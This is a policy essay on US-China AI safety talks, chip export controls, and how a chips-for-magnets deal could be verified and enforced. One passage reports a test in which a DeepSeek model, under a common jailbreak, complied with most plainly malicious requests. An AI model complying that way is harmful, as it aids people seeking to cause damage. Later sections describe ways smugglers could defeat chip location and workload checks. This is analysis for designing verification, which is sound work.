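The two governments have published nothing that obliges either of them to use the channel. Bessent said each side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements do not identify who will staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. The statements also do not define a serious incident.

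Nuclear diplomacy offers more exact models. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accident that might detonate one of their nuclear weapons and create a risk of nuclear war. In 1986 Moscow did not admit the Chernobyl disaster until Swedish instruments had detected the radiation. Governments then adopted a convention that requires a state to report the time, place and nature of any nuclear accident whose fallout could harm another country.

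*The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), an essay by the student Charlie Andrade in China Focus, argues that a warning channel of this kind enforces itself because both countries are vulnerable to the same disasters. Shared vulnerability does give each country a reason to want warnings, but sending one is less attractive because it would reveal that a laboratory had lost control of a model, and perhaps what the model could do. A government might hope to fix the problem before anyone noticed, as Moscow did after the Chernobyl accident in 1986.

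A channel can also fail because nobody answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call with his US counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. Regular test messages and named duty officers would build that habit at little cost, without either side giving up computing power.

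### Talking from a lead

McGuire wants the dialogue to cover only safety while Washington tightens its export controls as far as it can. He argues that Beijing worries more about falling behind than about terrorists using AI, and treats safety talks as a way to obtain technology. He thinks China will not accept limits that would slow it down as long as it believes it can catch up. A wide and growing American lead would change that, in his view, because Chinese leaders would start to fear American AI and value even modest limits on it. They would also be more likely to comply with an agreement, since better American models would help Washington catch them cheating.

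The argument explains why China might negotiate but not why the United States would. A country two years ahead would have little reason to accept limits on its own models, and even less reason to keep to them later. McGuire says China would have little leverage in such a negotiation. Beijing would notice that too, and might try to catch up or resort to sabotage instead of signing the agreement.

Anthropic argues that an American lead would allow more caution. If Chinese laboratories are close behind, it expects companies in both countries to skip tests to release models sooner, and governments to avoid rules that might slow those companies down. It also cites signs that Chinese laboratories take fewer precautions. In 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results. The US government's testing centre found that a DeepSeek model complied with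 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for American models.

These figures are a good reason to want Chinese laboratories to test more, but they don't show that a larger American lead would make them do so. A company that is further behind has more reason to hurry, and Chinese models are often released worldwide as downloads whose safeguards anyone can remove. A wider gap might therefore make American companies more careful and Chinese ones less so.

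American companies also race one another. A two-year lead over Moonshot would not let Anthropic relax if OpenAI were two weeks behind. Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview shows that a leading company can exercise some restraint, but on 9 June, about two months after announcing that model, it released a version with added safeguards to the public.

The present lead has not made the US government cautious either. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen he again opposed global regulation. Anthropic, which hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months, could answer that the present seven months is too short to feel safe. But a president who sees every rule as a threat to the lead could resist guardrails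 for the same reason with a 24-month lead.

Bessent has credited the US lead with making the talks possible, telling CNBC in May that the two countries would not be having the same discussions if China "were this far ahead of us". He may well be right about why Washington is willing to talk, but the lead explains little about Beijing's willingness, since by McGuire's account the Chinese government had long wanted such a dialogue. Beijing's existing interest is also a good reason not to offer chips in exchange for talks.

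### Paying with looser controls

The journalist Sebastian Mallaby initially supported the chip controls, but by 2026 he thought they had failed, because Chinese models were only six months behind. He told The Wire China that if a safety agreement required the "sweetener" of loosening or removing the controls, that "would be a trade worth considering". He would not give up the controls without an agreement.

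Mallaby separates the danger that China will use AI against the United States from the danger that criminals and terrorists will use it against everyone. He thinks mutual deterrence can handle the first, as it did with the Soviet Union. To address the second, he wants both governments to review powerful models before release, as regulators review medicines, and to stop developers from publishing the models' weights. An American rule alone would not be enough, since a terrorist could download a Chinese model instead. Other countries would have to accept these rules, he argues, because none has an independent supply of chips and models.

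His interviewer, Eliot Chen, raised a difficulty. A Chinese executive had told Mallaby he was unsure how much longer his company could keep publishing its weights, and Beijing has its own reasons to restrict a model that could disrupt Chinese networks. If China is going to close its strongest models anyway, the United States would be giving up chips for nothing. There is some evidence that it will, since Beijing, as MacCarthy reported, has been moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed.

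Mallaby replied that China might restrict such a model at home while letting companies export it, because the damage would then fall on Western networks. A promise not to do that would have some value to the United States and would be unusually easy to check, because publishing weights is a public act. But as in any exchange of chips for future conduct, the United States could not take the chips back if China broke its promise. It would do better to offer something it can withdraw, such as licences for rented computing power that end if a Chinese company publishes a dangerous model.

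How much to offer depends on how much the controls are worth. If they hold China back by only a few months, as Mallaby believes, the United States would give up little by relaxing them. McGuire, his colleague at the Council on Foreign Relations, expects the chip shortage to hurt China more as models need more computing power. If that forecast is right, Mallaby's proposal would have the United States trade away the controls shortly before they became more valuable.

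Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, opposes trading any chip access for safety agreements. He argues that AI safety is a changing technical problem and that solving it takes sustained desire, so a government that acts only to win a concession will do it half-heartedly. If loosened export controls are all that Chinese officials want from the dialogue, he says, Washington should walk away. His objection is strong for work inside laboratories, where engineers can run a required test without trying hard to find anything. It is weaker for a ban on publishing model weights, which works even if the company resents it.

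### Keeping chips out of the talks

Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, worries more about how tighter controls affect safety talks than about what must be traded for an agreement. In a reply to Anthropic quoted by Domino Theory, he argues that describing Chinese progress as the product of theft, loopholes and authoritarian ambition will "make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier".

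The Geneva meeting seems to support his view, since the Chinese delegation spent its time on export controls. But McGuire cites the same meeting as evidence that China uses safety talks to get chips. MacCarthy and Schonander blame the mismatch between American engineers and Chinese diplomats, who had little technical work to discuss. One meeting is not enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

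November 2026 was a slightly better test. Washington issued its remote-access rule three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and Beijing condemned it. Xi still called for closer coordination on AI risks and, according to Bessent, accepted the military principle. The new controls evidently did not stop the presidents from talking about safety. But Triolo's warning was about technical exchanges, and it will take longer to see whether Chinese engineers become less forthcoming. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) think the new curbs could still strain relations.

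MacCarthy and Schonander want a regular exchange among experts in which neither side trades concessions. It would cover a short list of technical risks, such as cyberattacks, help with biological or nuclear weapons, and errors that could damage power grids or hospitals. They would leave out export controls, Chinese access to American models and any pressure on China to stop publishing model weights. They also want Washington to send senior officials as well as engineers, in case Beijing again sends politicians.

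Both sides should keep safety talks separate from their competition over AI. Chinese officials should not use the talks to win chips, and American officials should not use them to hold back Chinese models. The second condition deserves more attention than it gets in Washington. If every American safety proposal also slowed China down, Chinese officials would reasonably suspect that the proposals were designed to do so.

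Sheehan calls a similar approach "AI safety in parallel". Each government would make its own AI safer for the sake of its own security and tell the other how it did so. He thinks Americans should want even an adversary to adopt a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. The governments would need to limit carefully what they share, because a test for whether a model can design a new pathogen may come close to instructions for building a model that can. He also expects the United States to learn from China, because China has four years of experience registering and testing models and its researchers may find better safeguards.

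A dialogue would also let each side judge how seriously the other takes the problem. An official who claims to be testing for a certain risk will struggle with detailed questions if nobody is doing the testing. Each government has an excuse to race without precautions if it assumes the other is doing so. A good answer could correct that assumption, though Sheehan does not treat it as a guarantee.

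This approach suits precautions like the better tests in the table. It cannot produce a joint delay, because each country would still do better if only the other waited. Sheehan accepts that parallel action may not be enough, and MacCarthy and Schonander would allow red lines after the countries have built trust. If AI develops dangerous abilities before then, the two governments will need a bargain that the dialogue was designed to avoid.

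### What Beijing says it wants

Chinese officials describe AI safety and access to technology as one subject. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for testing and human control of AI. It also opposes technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply of AI technology, by which it means American export controls, among other things. Chinese diplomats who raise chips at a meeting on safety are therefore following published policy, whether or not they also hope for a concession. After the first dialogue, the Commerce Ministry said it would do the follow-up work in the trade consultations, where it can raise both subjects.

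Xi has publicly asked for more safety cooperation than Trump has. *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards at the White House in September while Trump resisted new curbs. This counts against the idea that Beijing must be given chips before it will discuss AI safety. It does not prove that Xi cares more about the danger, because the weaker competitor has an obvious interest in rules that slow the stronger one.

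In March 2024 several of China's leading AI researchers met Western colleagues in Beijing and signed a statement on red lines, under which no AI system should improve or copy itself without human approval, help design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. Mallaby had about 30 conversations about AI on an eight-day visit in 2026 and was surprised that people raised safety unprompted. But his Chinese translator warned him that this was an elite discussion and that few in the Communist Party wanted to do anything except accelerate.

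The evidence from official conduct is more mixed. Andrade, citing the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, reports that in the first six months of 2025 China matched its output of national AI safety standards for the three years before. McGuire points to military strategists who regard arms control as a "struggle" through which great powers protect their advantages, and who think Soviet concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. A government can regulate its own companies strictly and still distrust any limit that a rival proposes.

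### What the agreements of 1963 exchanged

McGuire and Mallaby both appeal to the Cold War. McGuire argues that nuclear talks achieved nothing until the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both governments. Nine months later they had agreed to a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. Mallaby instead emphasizes that Washington did not trust Nikita Khrushchev, who had put missiles in Cuba, but still made agreements with him.

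Under the hotline agreement of June 1963, each government installed and ran the terminal on its own territory. The Americans supplied teleprinters with the Latin alphabet and the Soviets supplied Cyrillic ones, so that each could read messages in the other's language. Both used a commercial Norwegian encryption machine, so neither had to reveal its own methods. None of this strengthened either side's forces. The agreed AI channel is a similar measure, and the hotline is a good precedent for setting it up without payment.

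Both sides gave something up under the test ban. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain promised not to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space or under water. Each accepted this limit because the others did too, as in a joint delay of AI releases. They could still test underground, because they had failed to agree on how many inspections a complete ban would need. Distant instruments could detect most of the tests they gave up.

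Neither side gave the other technology in exchange for these agreements, and the CoCom export controls stayed in force. In October 1963, two months after the signing, John F. Kennedy did allow American companies to sell wheat to the Soviet Union after a bad harvest there, but Moscow had to pay for it.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which Mallaby takes as his model, did include technology. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them, and the treaty promised them access to civilian nuclear technology under inspection. That is closer to trading chips for safety, but those countries had no nuclear weapons, while China already has some of the world's strongest AI. India, which never joined the treaty, showed the risk of relying on promises of peaceful use when it made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a Canadian-supplied reactor with heavy water from the United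 States.

Mallaby relays another objection to the comparison, from the legal scholar Jack Goldsmith. A treaty can allow reactors and forbid warheads because the two look quite different, but the same AI model can repair software or attack it, so the forbidden use is much harder to define. This objection matters less for the hotline, because a government can warn of an accident without agreeing on which uses of AI to ban.

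### Whether a wider gap makes the weaker side sign

These positions rest on different expectations of how the weaker side will behave. McGuire expects China to become more willing to accept limits as it falls further behind. Triolo's objection suggests that China would become less willing, because a country under growing pressure will see safety proposals as part of that pressure.

Nuclear history gives McGuire limited support. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed international control of atomic energy. Moscow refused and tested its own bomb three years later. In 1963, when the United States had roughly 28,000 warheads and the Soviet Union about 4,000, Moscow did sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty, but the treaty didn't limit the size of either arsenal. The Soviet Union then built missiles rapidly for years. The two countries first limited their long-range missiles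 in 1972, when Moscow had roughly caught up.

China's record is harder for McGuire to explain. It refused to join the test ban, which it denounced as a fraud. The ban would have stopped a country that had not yet tested a bomb while letting countries that already had bombs keep them. China tested its first bomb in the atmosphere in October 1964 and continued atmospheric tests until 1980. It also long refused to negotiate limits on nuclear weapons with Washington, which McGuire cites as evidence of bad faith. China had far fewer warheads than the United States throughout that time, so a wide gap was not enough to make it negotiate.

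He could reply that an AI gap would be more frightening because it might keep growing, whereas a few hundred warheads are enough to deter an attack. That is possible, and no past case resembles it closely. But an equal limit on both countries preserves the existing gap, so a country that expects to catch up within a year loses by accepting it, and would have to be frightened enough to accept it anyway. A country that no longer expects to catch up might welcome the limit, but the leader would then have less reason to offer it.

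This suggests that equal limits on AI development will be easiest to agree on when both countries expect to stay close. Selling chips to China could help by narrowing its gap with the United States, even if nobody called the sale a payment. But if Anthropic is right about close races, the same sale would make laboratories in both countries less careful until an agreement was in place. Neither effect would be large at the scale of H200 deliveries so far, which is probably tens of thousands of chips.

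## Whether a compute deal could be checked and kept

Suppose Washington and Beijing agreed on a three-year exchange. Nvidia could sell Chinese companies 240,000 H200s a year for civilian use, shipped 20,000 a month. In return, China would license 500 tonnes of rare-earth magnets a month for civilian factories in the United States. The numbers are invented. By the method used earlier, a year's quota of chips would advance Chinese AI by two weeks to two and a half months.

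Both governments could easily check the quantities. American customs officers record magnet imports, and licensed H200s pass through the United States on their way to China. It would be much harder to check how the goods are used. Washington would want to know that no Chinese military laboratory was using the chips, and Beijing would want to know that no American missile factory was using the magnets, but neither government lets the other inspect such places.

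### Setting the quota

Negotiators would first have to decide how old an "older chip" must be. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, an analysis of the 2025 decision to sell the H20, contrasts two approaches. The Biden administration kept the performance limit fixed, so the gap between what China could buy and the best American chips grew. A "sliding scale" would instead raise the limit as Huawei's chips improved, so that Nvidia could keep competing in China. Rhodium points out that a sliding scale would give Beijing a second reason to support Huawei, because every better Huawei chip would also push Washington to let Nvidia sell China a better one.

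The negotiators could avoid this by setting a fixed lag behind Nvidia's best chip. If China could always buy the previous generation, it would get Blackwell chips once Nvidia's Rubin generation replaced them. But a B200 has about 2.3 times the total processing performance (TPP) of an H200, so a quota of 240,000 chips would then provide much more computing power. A quota written in TPP would prevent that, because 3.8 billion units a year would cover either 240,000 H200s or about 105,000 B200s.

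The quota would also have to cover weaker chips. A limit on H200s alone would not cover the more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards that Chinese companies have ordered, and Nvidia could design another product that falls just outside the limit.

Finally, negotiators would have to specify in the text what happens if the chips don't arrive. Beijing has held back most H200 imports, and Nvidia stopped shipping in November 2026 without an order from Washington. China could reduce its obligation by refusing imports if it owed magnets only for chips that reached its companies. But if it owed them for every chip Washington licensed, it would have to supply magnets even when Nvidia chose not to ship. It would probably be fairest for China to owe magnets for the chips Nvidia offered to deliver.

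### Finding out where chips are

A quota limits China's computing power only if few other chips reach the country. Location checks would therefore be most useful outside China, in places such as Malaysia where smugglers obtain chips.

The usual way to locate a chip is to measure delay. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the round trip. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes five milliseconds, the chip must be within 500 kilometres of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away. Measurements from several servers narrow the area.

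Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rated this method highly feasible but fairly imprecise, and expected it to take two to four years. Avellar and Grunewald's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports that engineers have since built a rudimentary prototype for Nvidia's H100. It estimates a cost of less than $1 million for the software on the chips and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the servers. These costs are very small compared with Nvidia's profits.

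Outsiders can roughly check a chip's location without Nvidia's help. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) located a rented chip by timing signals from public measuring points around the world. Of the 169 points that responded, one gave a time that was physically impossible for its registered location. The method discarded that result by finding the area consistent with most of the measurements.

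A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its replies. Making it seem nearer is harder, but they could take over one of the trusted servers, or extract the chip's secret key and leave a decoy in Malaysia to answer for a chip in China. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying the chip by its physical variations instead of its key. Their program makes parts of the chip race to increase a shared counter. The order in which they succeed varies slightly from chip to chip because of tiny manufacturing differences.

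In a test on 24 H200s, the program identified the right chip in 98.8 percent of single attempts, and in every case when it used the better of two. Nobody has shown that this works for hundreds of thousands of chips, or that a chip's fingerprint stays the same as the chip ages or changes temperature. The test also cannot yet show very well where a chip is, because each run took about 2.9 seconds, and a variation of half a percent in that time would hide some 1,450 kilometres of distance.

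None of this would do much to police H200s that China had bought legally, because location checks are too coarse to tell one building from another. Early demonstrations were accurate to a few hundred miles, according to *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, a California think tank. Beijing would also have to allow trusted servers on its territory. In early 2026, Nvidia's location software seemed to work only on Blackwell-class chips, which the imagined deal excludes.

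### Finding out what chips are doing

Researchers have made more progress on identifying what a chip is doing, at least in the laboratory. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of a single H200 chip and recorded the current while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. From five seconds of recording, their program distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. Training was recognizable mainly by a brief dip in power each time the chip updated the model's weights.

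They then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways, testing each against a detector trained on the other disguises. The detector caught three of them at least 99 percent of the time. The fourth, which trained only a small add-on to the model and mixed the work with ordinary queries, was caught 48 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule that looked for the dip raised that to at least 98 percent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, so cheating would be slower even if it went undetected.

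*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a detector trained only on permitted work, which flags anything else and so needs no examples of cheating. It caught all 188 periods of training hidden within inference, typically after three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

The weak point is the recording of permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector is recording, the detector may accept training as normal. In one test, Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 recorded stretches used to set the alarm threshold. The detector then missed every instance of one kind of hidden training and raised no false alarms that might have revealed the problem. To prevent this, an inspector would have to control the chip during the recording, which a Chinese company might not allow.

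Both experiments used a single chip, and Kimpson's used a very small model. A real system would need sealed probes on thousands of chips and people to guard them. It could enforce a deal that allowed inference but banned training. But Beijing wants H200s mainly for training, so it would offer fewer magnets for such a deal. Power draw also cannot show whether a model has a military use, such as identifying ships, or a civilian one, such as identifying shoes.

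### Inspecting H200s inside China

The H200 licences already include many of the terms this deal would need. The seller must identify the end users, disclose anyone who will use the chips remotely and restrict resale. Tang and Tran consider these terms very hard to audit. A buyer can move chips after import, a shell company can hide the real user, and Chinese policy deliberately mixes civilian and military research.

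*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for verifying AI agreements. Seven rely on inspectors on site, four use monitoring devices on the chips, and four use devices outside them. Avellar and Grunewald also rate visits as highly effective, but inspectors need to be invited and can be fooled. In the Supermicro smuggling case, prosecutors say the defendants filled a data centre with dummy servers carrying copied labels and serial numbers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing whether the machines run.

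They also propose requiring owners to send randomly chosen chips to an American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. This would cause little disruption, since data centres already replace failed chips. If 10 percent of the chips had left the country, a request for 50 would include at least one missing chip 99.5 percent of the time. If 1 percent had left, inspectors would need to request about 300 to have a 95 percent chance of including a missing chip.

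But this test shows only that a chip is still in the country, not who is using it. A military laboratory in Beijing could unplug an H200, send it to the embassy for the test and plug it back in afterward. The test would therefore work badly in China, where the chips are supposed to be, though it would work well in Malaysia, where a missing chip has probably been smuggled out.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also lacks the staff and technology for a large inspection programme. Avellar and Grunewald say the $450 million the administration requested for BIS for fiscal 2027 would not fully close the gap. They suggest using private auditors, but the United States has no system for accrediting them. Washington should therefore set the quota as if the Chinese military could use any of the chips. If 240,000 chips would be too many on that assumption, Washington should choose a smaller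 quota rather than rely on better paperwork to make it safe.

### Rental, instalments and snapback

Renting out the same computing power from a data centre in Malaysia would make checking easier. Operators already measure usage to bill their customers, and an auditor could calculate each customer's total as

operations = peak speed × share of that speed used × seconds × number of chips

Running 16-bit calculations at 40 percent of peak speed for 30 days, 10,000 H200 chips perform about 10²⁵ operations. A customer could hide a large project by dividing it among operators. Members of Tang and Tran's working group noted that if a customer can split a job across ten clusters, the limit for each may have to be ten times lower. Operators would then have to compare records, including those of universities and start-ups that had done nothing wrong.

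A supplier that rents out computing power can also cut off access later, though the customer keeps any model it has trained. A company that owns its chips is less exposed to changes in American policy, so China would probably give fewer magnets for rented computing power than for chips.

If Washington sells the chips outright, it could release each monthly instalment only after the previous month's magnets have arrived. China could then gain at most 20,000 chips by stopping deliveries. If Washington instead keeps shipping chips while officials take three months to establish a breach, China gains 60,000. Each chip shipment should therefore depend on whether the magnets have arrived at the port, without requiring proof of bad faith.

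Instalments work less well if either side builds up a stock. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong in November would equal two and a half years of this quota. Depending on who owns them, Beijing could let them in and then stop sending magnets. American factories could likewise stockpile magnets. A fixed end date is also a problem, because in the last month neither side has a future delivery to lose.

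A snapback term restores a suspended restriction automatically after a breach. The best-known example is the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia and China therefore could not use their vetoes to protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany triggered the term in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. But Iran still had the enriched uranium and the expertise it had acquired in the meantime. Restoring chip controls would likewise not recover chips already delivered.

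A snapback that restores every restriction at once is also hard to use for a small offence. Few presidents would end a truce because magnets were 10 percent short. A proportional term would be more believable. For example, if only 350 of the 500 tonnes arrived, Nvidia would ship 14,000 chips the next month instead of 20,000, and neither government would need to accuse the other of anything.

### Who could undo the deal in Washington

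Congress is closer to limiting chip sales than at any time since the controls began. On 8 December 2026, a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which includes three measures on chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The table shows where the main bills stood on that date.

| Bill | What it would do | Status |
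|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for 18 months and give Congress power over advanced chip exports | In the defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Require companies to track exported AI chips | Passed by the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March; in the defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Push allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment | In the defence bill, in a softened form |
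| Remote Access Security Act | Extend export-control law to rented computing power | Passed the House; the Senate had not acted by mid-November. The defence bill would separately require a licence rule for remote access |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Reward people who report illegal exports | Passed the Senate unanimously in May |
| SAFE Chips Act | Write the chip limits of late 2025 into law | Introduced in the Senate in December 2025 |

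The first three bills have support in both parties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act unanimously, and Chatham House noted that the committee advanced other export-control bills in late April. By mid-July the committee had approved versions of all three, according to a news report republished by Senator Jim Banks's office (*Tech*, 2026). Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, led the effort to add them to the Senate's defence bill.

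The defence bill has been more divisive. Senate Democrats voted against starting debate on it in July because of its cost and the war with Iran. The House passed its own version that month by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, whose approval was the last needed, agreed to attach the chip measures (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Both chambers still have to pass the final text, and the president has to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures have a good chance of becoming law.

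The Blackwell ban would still allow the imagined deal, which covers only older chips. It could help keep the deal stable, since Beijing would have less reason to hold out for Blackwells. But an 18-month ban enacted in December would end in June 2028, halfway through the deal's three years. If Congress's new power over exports covers the H200, lawmakers could also block shipments that the president had promised.

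The Chip Security Act would help with checking, but not immediately. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism. Periodic audits would satisfy the requirement, so chips might never report their locations. Rehman argues that inspections should be random because operators can prepare for audits they can predict. The Supermicro case supports this criticism.

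The Congress elected in November takes office on 3 January 2027, a week before the truce expires. Any bill that has not become law by then must be reintroduced. The new Congress could also pass a statute overriding a deal the president made with Xi without congressional approval. A president can relax limits quickly, too. The Office of Senator Pete Ricketts (2025) announced the SAFE Chips Act on 4 December 2025 to write Trump's then-current limits into law, and Trump loosened those limits four days later.

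The executive branch may be no more predictable. Rhodium Group reports that in mid-2025 BIS was drafting several new measures to contain Chinese chipmaking while the White House was bargaining with Beijing. Rhodium also points out that Lutnick described the H20 as part of the magnet deal, contradicting Bessent, who had assured the Senate that Washington would not trade chips for rare earths. Washington had restricted the H20 by a letter to Nvidia and, three months later, had still not published a rule. A Chinese negotiator would want any promise in writing, naming the agency that had to carry it out.

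### Allies, host countries and companies

Several allies could weaken a deal over H200s and magnets, even though none of them has to sign it. Customs officers in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand would have to help stop chips from reaching China outside the quota, and they have less reason to help if Washington is selling China 20,000 chips a month anyway. The random recalls would also need a registry of chip owners, which would depend on foreign governments and resellers to report sales.

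The MATCH Act could also disrupt the deal. McGuire told Shepardson and Freifeld that even the softened version would ban the use of American technology in several advanced tools that companies can still export to China. The Netherlands and Japan would lose sales, and Beijing might withhold the magnets in response, even though the imagined deal does not cover equipment. Beijing has already objected to the legislation, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* when the three bills moved towards the defence bill in July.

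Washington could reduce this danger by promising to consult before adding related controls, though the promise would not bind Congress. Washington could also tell the allies in advance which controls it will not trade. Chatham House argues that a country acting alone leaves gaps between jurisdictions.

Companies find gaps even when governments cooperate. Rhodium describes how Huawei used two little-known Chinese design firms, Sophgo and PowerAir, to obtain processors from TSMC for its own AI chips. Legal responsibility also weakens along the supply chain. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia is not liable for what a reseller does with its chips unless Nvidia knows that the reseller intends to divert them. Nvidia must ask questions when it sees warning signs, which careful smugglers try to avoid producing.

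### How China could withhold without breaking the deal

In China, the Commerce Ministry licenses rare-earth exports, the state planning agency approves H200 purchases, and the internet regulator can object to a chip on security grounds. Any one of them could obstruct the exchange even if the others kept to it.

Beijing can also discourage imports through purchasing rules. Tang and Tran cite reports that it has made some approvals of foreign chips conditional on buying domestic ones in a ratio of 70 to 30. According to Rhodium, the planning agency issued energy-efficiency rules in 2024 that technically barred data centres from installing the H20. Such rules could deter companies from buying foreign chips even if officials did not enforce them.

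Export licences are even easier to slow down. Suppose an American factory keeps 30 days' worth of magnets and a Chinese licence normally takes 30 days. If officials start taking 75 days, the next delivery arrives 45 days late and the factory stops for 15 days, though nobody has refused an application. The ministry could blame incomplete forms or a shortage of staff, and sometimes that might be the real reason.

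It would help if the agreement treated a licence as granted after 30 days, but Chinese customs officers would still have to let the goods leave. Counting deliveries is more reliable, because the next chip shipment would depend on whether the magnets had arrived, whatever the reason for a delay. China would need the same protection, since BIS can also leave an application undecided.

### Which terms answer the commitment problem

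A term solves the commitment problem if it makes the deal worth keeping later, when one side would otherwise gain by breaking it. Other terms can still help by reducing the damage from a breach or delaying the point at which a side would gain from one.

| Term | Effect on the commitment problem | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding scale or fixed lag | Delays it | China keeps each generation of chips and can then ask for the next |
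| Quota in TPP | Delays it | Each year's gain is limited, but the chips accumulate |
| Location and use checks | Do not answer it alone | They reveal some cheating but impose no cost |
| Rental instead of sale | Partly answers it | The supplier can stop the computing but cannot recover trained models |
| Instalments tied to deliveries | Answer it for a time | Each side loses future supplies by stopping |
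| Snapback of all restrictions | Delays it | It stops new sales but leaves earlier chips in place |
| Proportional snapback | Strengthens instalments | Small shortfalls bring small, believable penalties |
| 18-month Blackwell ban | Delays it | It keeps a president from offering more until the ban ends |

Instalments work only while both countries need the next delivery. Huawei plans to match the H200 in late 2027, and MP Materials plans to start commissioning its large American magnet factory in 2028. If both succeed, then by the third year of the deal China will value the chips less and the United States will value the magnets less. Two one-year agreements, each renewed only if deliveries were complete, would therefore be safer than a promise for all three years.
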